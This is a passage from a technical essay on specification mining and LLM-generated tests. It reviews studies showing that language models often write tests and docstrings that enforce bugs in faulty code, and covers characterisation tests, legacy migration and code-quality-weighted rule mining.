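| ALP | Random sample of 500 uses | 44.7% | 54.8% |

The labels give ALP information about correctness that frequencies lack, and ALP does better on both tests. But more than half of its warnings are still false. MUDetectXP does noticeably worse on the random sample than on MUBench. MUBench includes misuses that earlier detectors had found, so it may be easier for detectors of that kind. Neither test is fully reliable, since the people who judged the random sample agreed only moderately before discussing their differences, and Kang and Lo found that one of the "misuses" in MUBench was actually correct.

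The choice of test set matters even more for *AFGNN* (Pirapuraj, Mondal and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector of the same name built with a graph neural network. The detector represents a piece of code as a graph, with lines of code as nodes and the flow of data and control as edges. The network turns each graph into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar lists into clusters. AFGNN treats large clusters as correct use and small ones as potential misuse, so it still equates common behaviour with correct behaviour. Its precision is 52.2% and its recall is 86.2%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.65, and the paper presents this as a clear improvement over earlier detectors, the best of which scored 0.54.

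However, half of their 324 test examples were misuses. A program that always answered "misuse" would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of 0.67. The published figures imply that AFGNN flagged about 140 of the 162 misuses, but also about 128 of the 162 correct uses. If misuses made up 23% of the examples, as in Kang and Lo's random sample, the same error rates would give a precision of about 25%, hardly better than the 23% from picking examples at random. Pirapuraj and colleagues also chose the dividing line between large and small clusters that gave the best score on these same examples. The comparison with earlier detectors is doubtful because their scores come from other experiments, in which precision usually meant the share of real misuses among warnings about whole projects.

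Tests of detectors based on language models can be even easier. LLMAPIDet prompts ChatGPT with rules derived from known misuses to find similar ones. It found 48 of 291 misuses of deep-learning libraries, a recall of 16.5%. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (2025) later compared it with a newer detector on 38 misuses of other libraries, and reported only recall for this comparison. A test containing only misuses can't produce a false alarm, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score. LLMAPIDet's low recall is weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than the version of ChatGPT it used.

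## Do language models copy a bug when they write tests and specifications from the code?

Software engineers had tools for writing tests from code long before they had language models. Two well-known ones for Java are Randoop and EvoSuite, which DICE uses to look for counterexamples. EvoSuite evolves sequences of calls to reach as much of the program as possible, while Randoop builds them at random, guided by the results of earlier calls. A test also needs an assertion about the output. Neither tool has information about the correct output, so each runs the program and uses the output it observes in the assertion.

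For `withdraw`, a tool of this kind might produce these tests:

```
def test0():
    var0 = withdraw(120, 20)
    assert var0 == 100

def test1():
    with raises(Refused):
        withdraw(300, 300)
```

Both pass. But `test1` records the refusal of a full withdrawal, so it will fail as soon as somebody repairs the function.

Tests like these are meant for regression testing, which checks that later changes haven't broken behaviour that used to be right. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, explain that the tools that generate them can't find logical errors in the current version, because they assume it is correct. The tools can still find crashes, and Randoop also looks for violations of some general API contracts.

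A language model has more information to work from. Its prompt (the input text) usually contains names and comments as well as instructions for the computer, and its training data included a great deal of other code. Both may suggest behaviour that the faulty code lacks.

### A test that asserts the wrong result

Java has several types that can hold text, including `String` and `StringBuilder`. The method `StringUtils.equals`, from a widely used library, should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" whichever type holds it. A faulty version returned false when one was a `String` and the other a `StringBuilder`. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, show what a language model wrote when they asked it to test this version:

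```
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

From the corrected version, the same model wrote the opposite:

```
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The corresponding pair for `withdraw` would be:

```
def test_cannot_withdraw_full_balance():
    with raises(Refused):
        withdraw(300, 300)

def test_can_withdraw_full_balance():
    assert withdraw(300, 300) == 0
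```

The wrong test makes the same check as `test1`, but its descriptive name makes the refusal look intentional. It is a *fault-enforcing* test, meaning it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. A *bug-finding* test does the reverse.

### Asking models to judge an assertion

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis tested whether models judge an assertion by the code or by what the code is for. They took tests from 24 open-source Java projects and asked each model whether the assertion was correct, showing it the class that the test was for. They then put a small bug into the method and asked about correct assertions again. This table gives the share of correct assertions that each model accepted:

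| Model | With correct code | With faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% |

Every model accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers, did best on correct code but had the largest drop, so it did worse than Codestral on faulty code. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy didn't change the pattern.

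The vagueness of the assertions partly explains the low figures for correct code. When the researchers asked the model for reasons, its answers were often that the assertion was true but too vague to be a useful test. The drop is harder to explain by vagueness, because the assertions were no vaguer than before.

Still, the models weren't judging by the code alone. The bugs were chosen to make the tests fail, so a model that read the code perfectly but had no idea of its purpose would have rejected all of these assertions. GPT-5-mini accepted 65% of them, though it may have overlooked some of the bugs. The results also don't show how often a model would accept a wrong assertion that agrees with a bug, which is the case that matters most for `withdraw`. The experiment's wrong assertions came from failed attempts to test the correct code, so they weren't designed to agree with a bug.

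### From judging tests to writing them

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 models write tests for 470 small Python exercises. They varied what the prompt contained and counted a test as correct if it passed on a correct solution. These are averages over the three collections of exercises they used:

| Prompt | Correct tests |
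|---|---|
| Task description and correct code | 73.9% |
| Task description only | 72.4% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% |
| Task description and faulty code | 47.1% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% |

The descriptions helped when the code was correct, so the models could use them. When the code was faulty, adding a description made almost no difference, even though it was the only reliable statement of the task in the prompt.

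Tests written from a description and faulty code also found fewer bugs. They exposed 38.1% of the bugs in a separate set of faulty solutions, compared with 47.4% for tests written from a description and correct code. When Huang and colleagues tried code from real projects, the rates were 7.1% with faulty code and 13.5% with correct code. That comparison is fragile because it covers only 41 of the 993 tasks they tried, as the models rarely produced a correct test for the others, and because a model gets credit only if all its tests for a task are correct. If correct tests count individually, the rates are 31.0% with faulty code and 35.3% with correct code.

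A test can be incorrect without copying the bug, so Huang and colleagues also measured how many tests passed on the faulty code. Of the tests written from correct code, 26.3% passed, compared with 34.8% of those written from faulty code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, object that this doesn't measure copying either, because faulty code behaves correctly on most inputs and a correct test will often pass on it. In their own data, about 94% of the tests that passed on faulty code also passed on the corrected version.

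They therefore ran every test on both versions. Their material was 318 faulty methods from 17 open-source Java projects, each with the correction that its developers eventually made. They used 11 models, two of them both with and without reasoning, which gives 13 settings. On average, each setting produced about 3,500 tests from each version of the code:

| | Written from faulty code | Written from corrected code |
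|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing tests | 138 (3.8%) | 16 (0.5%) |
| Bug-finding tests | 104 (3.0%) | 304 (8.5%) |

The percentages are small because most tests give the same result on the faulty and corrected versions. Among the tests that give different results, 57% of those written from faulty code enforce the bug, compared with 5% of those written from corrected code. So when a model had seen the faulty method and its test was affected by the bug, the test was slightly more likely to enforce the bug than to expose it.

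### Wrong inputs or wrong expectations

A test can miss a bug because none of its inputs trigger it. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) found that this explained 75% of the defects that models' valid tests missed. For example, a test suite for `withdraw` that never tries to empty an account misses the bug without copying it. *VIBEPASS* (2026), which evaluates models on writing tests that expose bugs, separately scores whether the input makes the faulty and correct programs behave differently.

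Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, separated missing inputs from wrong expectations. They had five models solve Python exercises, kept solutions with bugs that were fairly hard to detect, and then asked the models for tests. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the bugs. Tests requested after the faulty solution in the same conversation, as often happens when people program with an AI assistant, detected about 14%.

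The tests written from the description were often the least likely to use an input that triggers the bug. They still detected more bugs, apparently because they more often stated the correct output. Seeing the code may therefore help a model choose inputs but also lead it to expect the wrong outputs. In `withdraw`, for example, the comparison `amount < balance` makes withdrawing the whole balance an obvious case to test, but it also gives the wrong expected result.

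This is a problem for anyone who judges tests by coverage, the share of the code that they execute. Zhao and colleagues studied coverage using the same 318 methods and more than 100,000 generated tests. When the models worked from corrected code, models whose tests covered more branches tended to detect more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across the 13 settings. When they worked from faulty code, every correlation between coverage and bug detection was weak. A test that expects `withdraw` to refuse 300 executes the same faulty comparison as one that expects it to pay out.

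Researchers have commonly used coverage to evaluate how well models write tests. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier evaluations, and only the one by Huang and colleagues had considered faulty code in the prompt.

### Why a model might copy the bug

One explanation is that the code is the most specific evidence in the prompt. A description such as "customers can withdraw money up to their balance" can be read in more than one way, whereas the code specifies what happens in every case. Konstantinou and colleagues found, as Huang and colleagues had, that descriptions have little effect when the prompt also contains faulty code. Adding the description to the code improved bug detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the five models.

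If this explanation is right, hiding the code should help. Zhao and colleagues removed the body of each faulty method from the prompt and left its name, its parameters and the surrounding class. The number of methods with at least one fault-enforcing test fell from 62 to 29, and the number with at least one bug-finding test rose from 45 to 55. Many of the tests were poor guesses, and only 57% passed on either version of the code.

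Another explanation is that many tools run each test a model writes and discard or repair those that fail. If a tool kept only the tests that passed on the faulty code, it would keep all 138 of the fault-enforcing tests in the average setting and none of the 104 bug-finding tests. It would remove bug-finding tests even if the model had no tendency to copy bugs, because these tests fail on faulty code by definition.

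Repairing tests is less drastic, since a model may fix a typing error without changing the expected result. Zhao and colleagues sent error messages back to the models for three rounds. When the prompt contained faulty code, this added an average of 32 fault-enforcing tests and 18 bug-finding tests.

Training may also encourage models to copy bugs. A language model learns to continue a text plausibly. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey, notes that generated code generally follows what is most likely rather than what is most correct. Most published tests presumably pass on the code beside them, so a test that agrees with the code is a likely continuation even when the code is wrong. Chen and colleagues (2021) reported a similar effect in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Codex, an early code model, wrote worse code than it was capable of when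 its prompt contained subtle bugs.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this preference in the probabilities that models assign to tests. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a test T that follows code C, the researchers calculated the average log probability per token:

S(T, C) = (1/|T|) Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

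where |T| is the number of tokens in the test. They used three open models to score tests that other companies' models had written. With DeepSeek-V3, fault-enforcing tests scored −1.21 on average after the faulty code and −1.31 after the corrected code. Bug-finding tests moved the other way, from −1.30 to −1.23.

The difference of 0.10 is per token, so it accumulates over a whole test. If the logarithms are natural, a 100-token test with this average difference is more than 20,000 times as probable after the faulty code. The result shows that the preference isn't a quirk of how one model writes. It doesn't show what causes the preference, because a model that sensibly treated the code as its best evidence would produce the same shift.

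### Evidence against pure copying

The models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment wrote an average of 104 bug-finding tests from faulty code. A model that only copied the code's behaviour would have written none, so these models weren't merely doing what EvoSuite does. Such a model would also never flag a bug, or follow a method's name when the body does something else.

Names are one source of the extra information. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated their assertion experiment with developer-written tests, then replaced informative test names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` with names like `test0`, and variable names with ones like `var0`. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%, while Codestral's fell only from 88.6% to 84.9%. EvoSuite gives its tests similarly uninformative names, so a model that adds assertions to them, as in some tools, lacks a useful clue.

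Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, found what seems to be a direct counterexample to copying. They took 36 bugs from Java projects and, for each, a test that exposed it. They removed the assertions and asked GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, a model specialised in code, to write new ones. When the prompt included the whole faulty class, 53.6% of the completed tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one, compared with 40.7% when it included none of the code under test.

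Much of that gain came from tests that would at least compile, meaning that the computer could translate them into a runnable program. A model that can't see a class often gets the names of its methods wrong. Dividing the success rate by the share of tests that compiled gives a different picture:

| In the prompt | Tests that compiled | Bug-finding tests | Bug-finding share of those that compiled |
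|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 49.4% | 40.7% | 83% |
| Test and faulty method | 59.2% | 40.4% | 68% |
| Test and faulty class | 76.3% | 53.6% | 70% |

Tests that compiled were less likely to catch the bug when the model had seen the faulty code. This may be partly because the extra tests that compiled were for harder bugs. But the table contains no evidence that reading faulty code improves a model's idea of the right answer.

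Even so, 70% is a high rate for a model looking at faulty code, and the tests probably helped. One of them copies a list of permitted web-page elements, changes the original, and then needs an assertion about the copy. There is little reason to do this except to check that the copy hasn't changed. Whoever wrote the test had already found a useful case and set it up, whereas a model given only `withdraw` would have to do that itself.

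### Specifications written from faulty code

Zhao and colleagues also asked the models for docstrings, short descriptions of what a method does. A docstring that a model writes from the code is a mined specification in ordinary language, so it can encode a defect like any other. The researchers then had the models write tests from the docstring, with or without the code. This table gives the average number of methods, out of 318, with at least one test of each kind:

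| In the prompt | Fault-enforcing | Bug-finding |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 62 | 45 |
| Faulty code and docstring | 61 | 52 |
| Faulty code and instructions to look for bugs | 66 | 54 |
| Docstring only | 48 | 73 |
| Docstring only, written after looking for bugs | 42 | 87 |

The docstrings helped most when they replaced the code. Telling the model to look for bugs also worked much better when it used what it found to write a docstring and then wrote its tests without seeing the code again.

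One faulty method put a tooltip's text into a web page without escaping it (neutralising characters that have a special meaning in HTML). An ordinary docstring for this method stated that the text "should be properly escaped". This made escaping a precondition, so the mistake became the caller's. From this docstring, the model wrote three fault-enforcing tests and no bug-finding ones. A new docstring, written after instructions to look for bugs, stated that the method itself does the escaping. Five of the resulting tests gave different results on the faulty and corrected versions, and all five found the bug.

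Two people read all the docstrings that two of the models had written with these instructions:

| Docstring | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the corrected behaviour | 198 (62%) | 151 (47%) |
| Preserves the bug | 48 (15%) | 66 (21%) |
| Does neither | 72 (23%) | 101 (32%) |

So a model asked to be suspicious can often describe what the code should have done. These rates may overstate the models' ability, because the corrected versions come from open-source projects and the models may have seen them in training. Every method in this part of the experiment also contained a bug, so the models were always right to suspect one. But Zhao and colleagues also tried docstrings on the corrected methods, and found about as many false alarms as when the models worked from the code.

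### Do newer models copy less?

Being better at programming doesn't seem to make a model less likely to copy bugs. Huang and colleagues found no strong relationship between a model's ability to write correct code and how much faulty code harmed its tests. Zhao and colleagues studied later models and found that those that wrote the most bug-finding tests from corrected code also wrote the most fault-enforcing tests from faulty code. This is partly because some models write more tests of every kind, but the relationship was still fairly strong when measured in percentages rather than counts (a correlation of 0.72).

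Turning on reasoning slightly raised the share of fault-enforcing tests, from 3.5% to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 3.2% to 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that works through the code more carefully will presumably predict its output more accurately, even when a bug makes that output wrong.

The study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis includes more recent models. This table shows how many percentage points of bug detection each lost when the faulty code joined the task description in the prompt:

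| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 |

Asking the models to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check their own tests didn't remove the disadvantage. Having written the faulty code themselves didn't help the models much either. Each still lost between 8 and 18 points when it wrote its tests in the same conversation as its faulty solution, although Huang and colleagues had earlier found that models' own mistakes harmed their tests only about half as much as other mistakes did.

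The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these and may copy fewer bugs. Even the earlier models could find many more bugs when they worked differently. Claude 4 Sonnet found bugs in 41 of the 318 methods when it wrote tests directly from the code, and in 105 when it looked for bugs first and then worked from its own docstring. Models also do well when told what is wrong. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), the prompt described each bug and its correction, and the tests caught 20 of 29 Python bugs.

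How much a more capable model can help depends on the bug. Almost any programmer would agree about what a method called `equals` should do, so a capable model has good reason to reject code that does something else. The `withdraw` case is less clear. A model trained on a lot of banking software might treat the "less than" sign as a likely mistake and write a test in which a customer withdraws the full balance. That test would be wrong for a bank that requires at least 1 to stay in every account. The model would also be relying on what most other programs do, which is a poor guide when they share a mistake, as the apps that used ECB mode did.

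## What happens once a defect has been recorded as a requirement?

A fault-enforcing test passes while the bug is in place, so it causes no trouble until somebody repairs the code and the test fails. The developer must then decide whether the repair broke something or the test was wrong all along, and a test that has always passed tends to look trustworthy. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often a language model writes such tests for new changes to a program, and how long the tests would last.

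### Bugs planted in 145 pull requests

Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that developers had reviewed and merged into three Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They treated the merged code as correct and planted small faults in and around the functions the pull requests had changed, for example by swapping one comparison sign for another. This gave them 60,780 faulty versions.

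They discarded every version that the project's own tests caught, since developers wouldn't have merged it. To filter out changes that might have made no difference to what the program does, they kept a remaining version only if a language model, shown the original and altered functions, could write a test that told them apart within eight attempts. That left 17,538 faults.

For each fault, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a regression test. The model saw the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version. It could run its test and revise it for up to six turns, until the test passed on the faulty code and executed the changed lines. The researchers also kept tests that still failed after the last turn, which ordinary tools would throw away. They then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code, which sorts the tests into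 four classes:

| Class | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Bug-finding ("fault-revealing") | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

There were between 3.5 and 6.5 fault-enforcing tests for every bug-finding one. Of the tests an ordinary tool would have kept, 21% were fault-enforcing in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

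Many of the fault-enforcing tests (37% to 57%, depending on the project) expect the program to raise an error. In an example from SciPy, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, the routine that searches for the best values. This sketch, with invented names, shows how that can go wrong:

```
def fit(data, optimiser=None):
    if optimiser is not None:           # should be "is None"
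        optimiser = default_optimiser
    return optimiser(data)

def test_default_call():
    with raises(TypeError):
        fit(data)
```

A caller who doesn't choose an optimiser should get the default one, but a reversed check makes the call crash. The model wrote a test for SciPy that passes only if the call crashes, even though few programmers would want a function to fail in its most ordinary use.

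### Do the wrong tests last?

Charoosaei and colleagues then replayed each project's later history. After every later pull request, they planted the same fault again and reran its test. They followed 2,480 pairs of fault and test, some for more than a year. At the end, the test still enforced the fault in 85.5% of pairs in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas. In almost all the others, developers had rewritten the faulty lines, so the fault no longer existed. Only seven tests began to detect their fault, because newer code happened to crash on the faulty value.

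The simulation's design partly explains this persistence. A test of unchanged code will usually keep giving the same result, and nobody in the simulation read the tests, used the software or tried to fix anything. In reality, users would complain within days about a default call that always crashes. The projects' own tests are more informative, because real developers wrote them during other work. In SciPy, such a test later failed because of the planted fault in 36.3% of cases. The shares were much lower in pandas (7.6%) and Qiskit (6.1%).

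The researchers also let faults accumulate, up to 24 at once in the code, each with its own test enforcing it. By the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a test enforcing them. The projects' own tests caught 14% to 30% of the faults individually. Other tests failed only when all the faults were present together, so the true share could be higher, up to 57% in SciPy.

### How far the rates carry over

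Every pull request in the experiment contained a fault that the existing tests had missed, so the 8% to 17% can't be taken as the share of generated tests that are wrong in an ordinary project. If only one in ten pull requests contained such a fault, and the tests for the rest enforced nothing false, the share would be about 1% or 2%.

The faults were also mechanical. Charoosaei and colleagues found that many of the faults the model detected were obvious and unrealistic, so it might detect fewer real bugs. They used one small model, and suspect that a stronger one would detect fewer faults because it would be better at following the instruction to produce a passing test. But a stronger model might also recognise more faults.

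That instruction is the largest source of uncertainty. A model that first wrote the correct expectation would have seen its test fail and had several turns to change it to match the code. The experiment therefore can't separate a tendency to believe the code from pressure to agree with it, and Charoosaei and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment without the instruction. Because such instructions are common, they also suggest that tools report a failing test as a possible bug instead of repairing or discarding it.

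### Recording behaviour on purpose

Programmers sometimes deliberately copy a program's current output into a test. Michael Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, demonstrates this on a short, untidy function that seems to strip HTML tags from text. He names his first test `x`, because he doesn't yet know what the function does, and makes it expect `null`. The test fails, and the error message shows that the function returned "plain text". He pastes that into the test as the expected value and gives the test a better name.

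Another of Feathers's tests records that the function removes `<>` entirely. He says that whether this is a bug depends on the context. The function also has a clearer fault. At a closing tag, it skips four characters starting from the slash, which is right for `</h1>` but one too many for `</b>`. A characterisation test would therefore record that `<b>Total</b> due` becomes `Totaldue`.

Characterisation tests check whether a change to the code has altered its behaviour. For old code, there may be no better standard than the recorded behaviour because, as Feathers (2002) remarks, nobody knows whether the code is correct. The word *characterisation* is meant to be neutral, and *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) warns that the recorded behaviour may be neither correct nor desirable.

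A characterisation test for `withdraw` could be identical to a test that enforces the fault. When the test fails after a repair, someone who knows it is a characterisation test will check that the change was deliberate and update the test, but someone who takes it for a requirement may undo the repair. Readers may be unable to tell from the test which kind it is, particularly if it is named `test_cannot_withdraw_full_balance` and the person who wrote it has left.

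### When users depend on a bug

Early in his career, Feathers fixed a bug and users complained because they relied on the behaviour he had removed. He concludes that a system in production becomes, in a way, "its own specification". Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, generalises this. As Feathers quotes it in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, once an API has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", regardless of its documentation.

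Suppose another of the bank's programs divides each month's fees by the balance after the last withdrawal. The faulty `withdraw` never leaves a balance of zero, so the program has never had to handle one. Repairing `withdraw` would allow a zero balance and crash the program. The law predicts that such dependencies will exist, but not that they are worth protecting, and Feathers adds that users can force a project to maintain compatibility its developers don't want.

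Microsoft Excel stores dates as numbers that count the days from the start of 1900. In a well-documented error, it includes 29 February 1900, a day that never existed. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the error came from an earlier spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, where it made leap years easier to handle and did almost no harm. Excel copied it so that people could move worksheets between the two programs.

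Microsoft could correct the error but has chosen not to. A correction would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day, change the results of some formulas and break compatibility with other programs. If the error stays, the only problem is that Excel gives the wrong day of the week for dates before 1 March 1900, which few people use. LibreOffice, a free rival, follows the real calendar, so its early dates differ from Excel's. A user who reported the difference to LibreOffice was told that it is not a bug.

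### Copying an old system into a new one

Organisations face the same choice on a larger scale when they replace an old system whose code is the fullest surviving record of what it does. They have good reason to protect existing behaviour. In *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026), language models modernised 100 old PHP files. Of the original files, 83 passed the compatibility checks, but no more than 59 of any model's versions did. Most of the losses were in files that hadn't needed any changes.

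*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter approach at American Express. The team translated programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Java and ran both versions on the same inputs. A test counted as a match only if both versions ran the same sections of code, performed the same external operations in the same order and finished in the same state. All 166 tests matched for the largest program, which had 4,114 lines.

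They accept that this method reproduces bugs, including what they call "broken-as-usual" behaviour, which never met the original product definition but has become part of the product. They plan to translate faithfully first and improve the code afterwards. This order makes sense even for a team that wants to remove every bug, because if the team repaired bugs while translating, any difference between the two versions could be either a repair or a new mistake.

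*Move Fast and Fix Things* describes how GitHub replaced the code that merges developers' changes. GitHub ran the old and new code side by side on live requests, gave users the old result and logged every difference. Each mismatch showed only that the versions disagreed, so an engineer had to find out which one to correct. In one case the old code had accepted a merge with 768 conflicts. It reported the number of conflicts in a form that restarted from zero after 255, so 768, which is three times 256, came out as zero. In another case the new code was wrong because its developers had forgotten a step. Bugs common to both versions would have produced no mismatch.

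An organisation could derive requirements from its staff instead of its code. Karper, Tamburri and colleagues (2026), in *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough*, tried this at an energy company that wanted to replace its reporting software. Part of the aim was to avoid carrying over old functions that nobody needed any more. They interviewed users, managers and technical staff and drew up 105 requirements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.90 on whether each requirement met a need, but only 0.45 on whether the old software already met the requirement. The company therefore still needed evidence from the code, because staff were much less consistent in describing the existing software than in describing what they wanted.

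### Scoring a specification against the code

*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) describes how to check a written specification against an old system's code. A *probe* is a question about the program's behaviour, together with an answer that a language model has derived from the code. In the paper's example, a program gives a 15% discount on an order of exactly 1,000. A model that sees only the specification answers the same question, and another call to the model compares the two answers. The probe records a contradiction if the specification gives 20%, or a gap if it gives no answer. *Fidelity* is the share of probes on which the answers agree.

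A model revises the specification, using the contradictions and gaps as instructions. Each round uses new questions, and the score comes from a separate set that the reviser never sees. Erata and colleagues tested the method on CardDemo, a sample credit-card application, using 15 COBOL programs with about 12,000 lines. After seven revisions, fidelity on 911 unseen questions rose from 0.59 to 0.89. Contradictions fell from 120 to 46 and gaps from 256 to 59. A model that revised the specification by rereading the code, without any probes, reached 0.82.

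Each revision also breaks some answers that used to agree. If a revision repairs a fraction π of the failing probes and breaks a fraction r of the agreeing ones, fidelity changes from F to

(1 − r)F + π(1 − F)

On 13 of the programs, the first revision repaired 63.4% of the failing probes and broke 5.2% of the passing ones, which raised fidelity from 0.59 to 0.82. As fidelity rises, fewer probes remain to repair and more can break. Progress stops when repairs and breakages balance, at a fidelity of π/(π + r), where π is the repair rate and r is the break rate. In the final revision of all 15 programs, 21 probes improved and 21 got worse.

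Erata and colleagues state that their score measures whether the specification describes the code, and that intended changes to the old behaviour need a separate record. If the code mishandles a withdrawal of 300 from an account of 300, a probe of that case would therefore lead the reviser to replace a correct requirement with the bug, and the score would go up. The same thing happens when a model revises a specification to satisfy a verifier. If 5 of 100 probes concern defects, a specification that states the intended behaviour perfectly scores 0.95, while one that copies every defect scores 1.

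In one of their examples, a correct requirement was changed in this way because of an error in the probe rather than in the code. The CardDemo specification correctly stated that leaving the administrators' menu leads to the sign-on screen, but the probe's answer was that it leads back to the previous screen. The reviser changed the requirement to match, and the probe then counted as an improvement. An expert who checked 30 edits against the code found that five had introduced false claims.

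The individual contradictions may be more useful than the score. They are in business language, so somebody who knows the bank's policy could spot at once the wrong answer about the 300, which a reader of the source code could easily miss. *Uncovering Business Logic Bugs via Semantics-Driven Unit Test Generation* (2026) reports that many serious bugs of this type can't be found from code alone, because the intended behaviour is written down elsewhere.

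Even people who know the business don't always agree. Erata and colleagues asked five specialists to judge 24 problems that the probes had reported in a later run. On seven problems about data and rules, the specialists judged the problem genuine in 34 of 35 votes. On ten about screens and navigation, they split 24 to 24, with two abstentions, because they disagreed about which parts of the old interface a new system should keep.

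### Author, users and owner

Programmers can often treat existing behaviour as the requirement because what the author of a piece of code meant, what its users now rely on, and what its owner would choose on reflection are usually the same. But they can differ. Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't, and Microsoft's account leaves open whether this was a slip or a shortcut. Microsoft knowingly kept the extra day in Excel for compatibility with people's worksheets, so the error is part of Excel's intended behaviour. A specification miner could extract the same rule from either program.

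The bank faces a similar decision if its fee program depends on the faulty `withdraw`. Suppose it finds repairing both programs too expensive and announces a minimum balance of 1. The rule "the balance after a withdrawal is above zero" is then a requirement, although the code has not changed. The miner reports the same rule before and after the announcement.

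## What further evidence can tell a defect from an intention?

The bank could settle the question about `withdraw` by writing down what it wants, but it may have thousands of such functions and few people who could specify them. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that takes less work to obtain than a full specification but still adds information that the code's behaviour doesn't provide. They have used the quality and history of the code, experiments on it, developers' repairs, written descriptions, and users' answers to questions. Each replaces the assumption that the code is right with a weaker one. Code quality and experiments can remove many useless rules, but neither would expose the bug in `withdraw`. Repairs, descriptions and users' answers can expose it because they reflect somebody's view of what the function should do.

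### Trusting some code more than the rest

A miner that counts how often code follows a rule gives all code equal weight. Le Goues and Weimer, in *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining*, argue that this is a mistake because some code is much more likely to be right. Their earlier paper, *Specification Mining With Few False Positives*, compares the task to learning English grammar from high school students' essays, where it would make sense to rely mainly on the essays that passed.

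One specification miner looks for rules that a program must eventually call `b` after it calls `a`, such as unlocking after locking. It traces possible paths through the source code and scores them on seven measures of quality, including how recently and how often developers changed the code, how much its last author has contributed to the project, whether it was copied, how readable it is, and how often it is likely to run.

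Two candidate rules from Ptolemy, a design program, show how this can help. Ptolemy must call `doneReading` after `getReadAccess`. It often calls `isEvaluated` after `isConstant`, but doesn't have to. The z-score that Engler and colleagues used depends only on counts, and it put these rules close together in a list of 655. The quality of the code separates them:

| | Real rule: code that follows it | Real rule: code that breaks it | False rule: code that follows it | False rule: code that breaks it |
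|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of running | 39% | 4% | 31% | 58% |
| Highest readability score (out of 1) | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Average revision of last change (out of 29,324) | 15,387 | 20,884 | 25,189 | 19,238 |

Code that breaks a real rule contains a bug, so one would expect it to be less used, less readable and more recently changed than code that follows the rule. In Ptolemy, all three differences held for code that broke a real rule, and all three were reversed for code that broke the false rule.

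The miner combines these measures with the usual counts. It multiplies each feature fᵢ by a coefficient cᵢ and reports the rule if the total, Σ cᵢfᵢ, exceeds a cut-off. The researchers found the coefficients using rules that people had labelled as real or false after reading the code, comments and documentation. The method therefore depends partly on human judgements about what programs should do.

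Le Goues and Weimer tested the miner on 12 Java programs totalling about 1.5 million lines. Of the rules it reported, 63% were false, compared with 89% for their previous miner. The new miner found only 72% of the real rules that the old one had found. But the programs broke the new miner's real rules in 884 places, compared with 663 for the old miner's. The researchers didn't check how many of these violations were errors.

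A stricter version of the miner reported only one false rule, a rate of 3%, but found about a third as many real rules as the old miner. The false rule required a program to commit every database transaction it begins. A program may cancel a transaction instead, but very little of the code did so, and the quality measures did not help distinguish a near-universal habit from a requirement.

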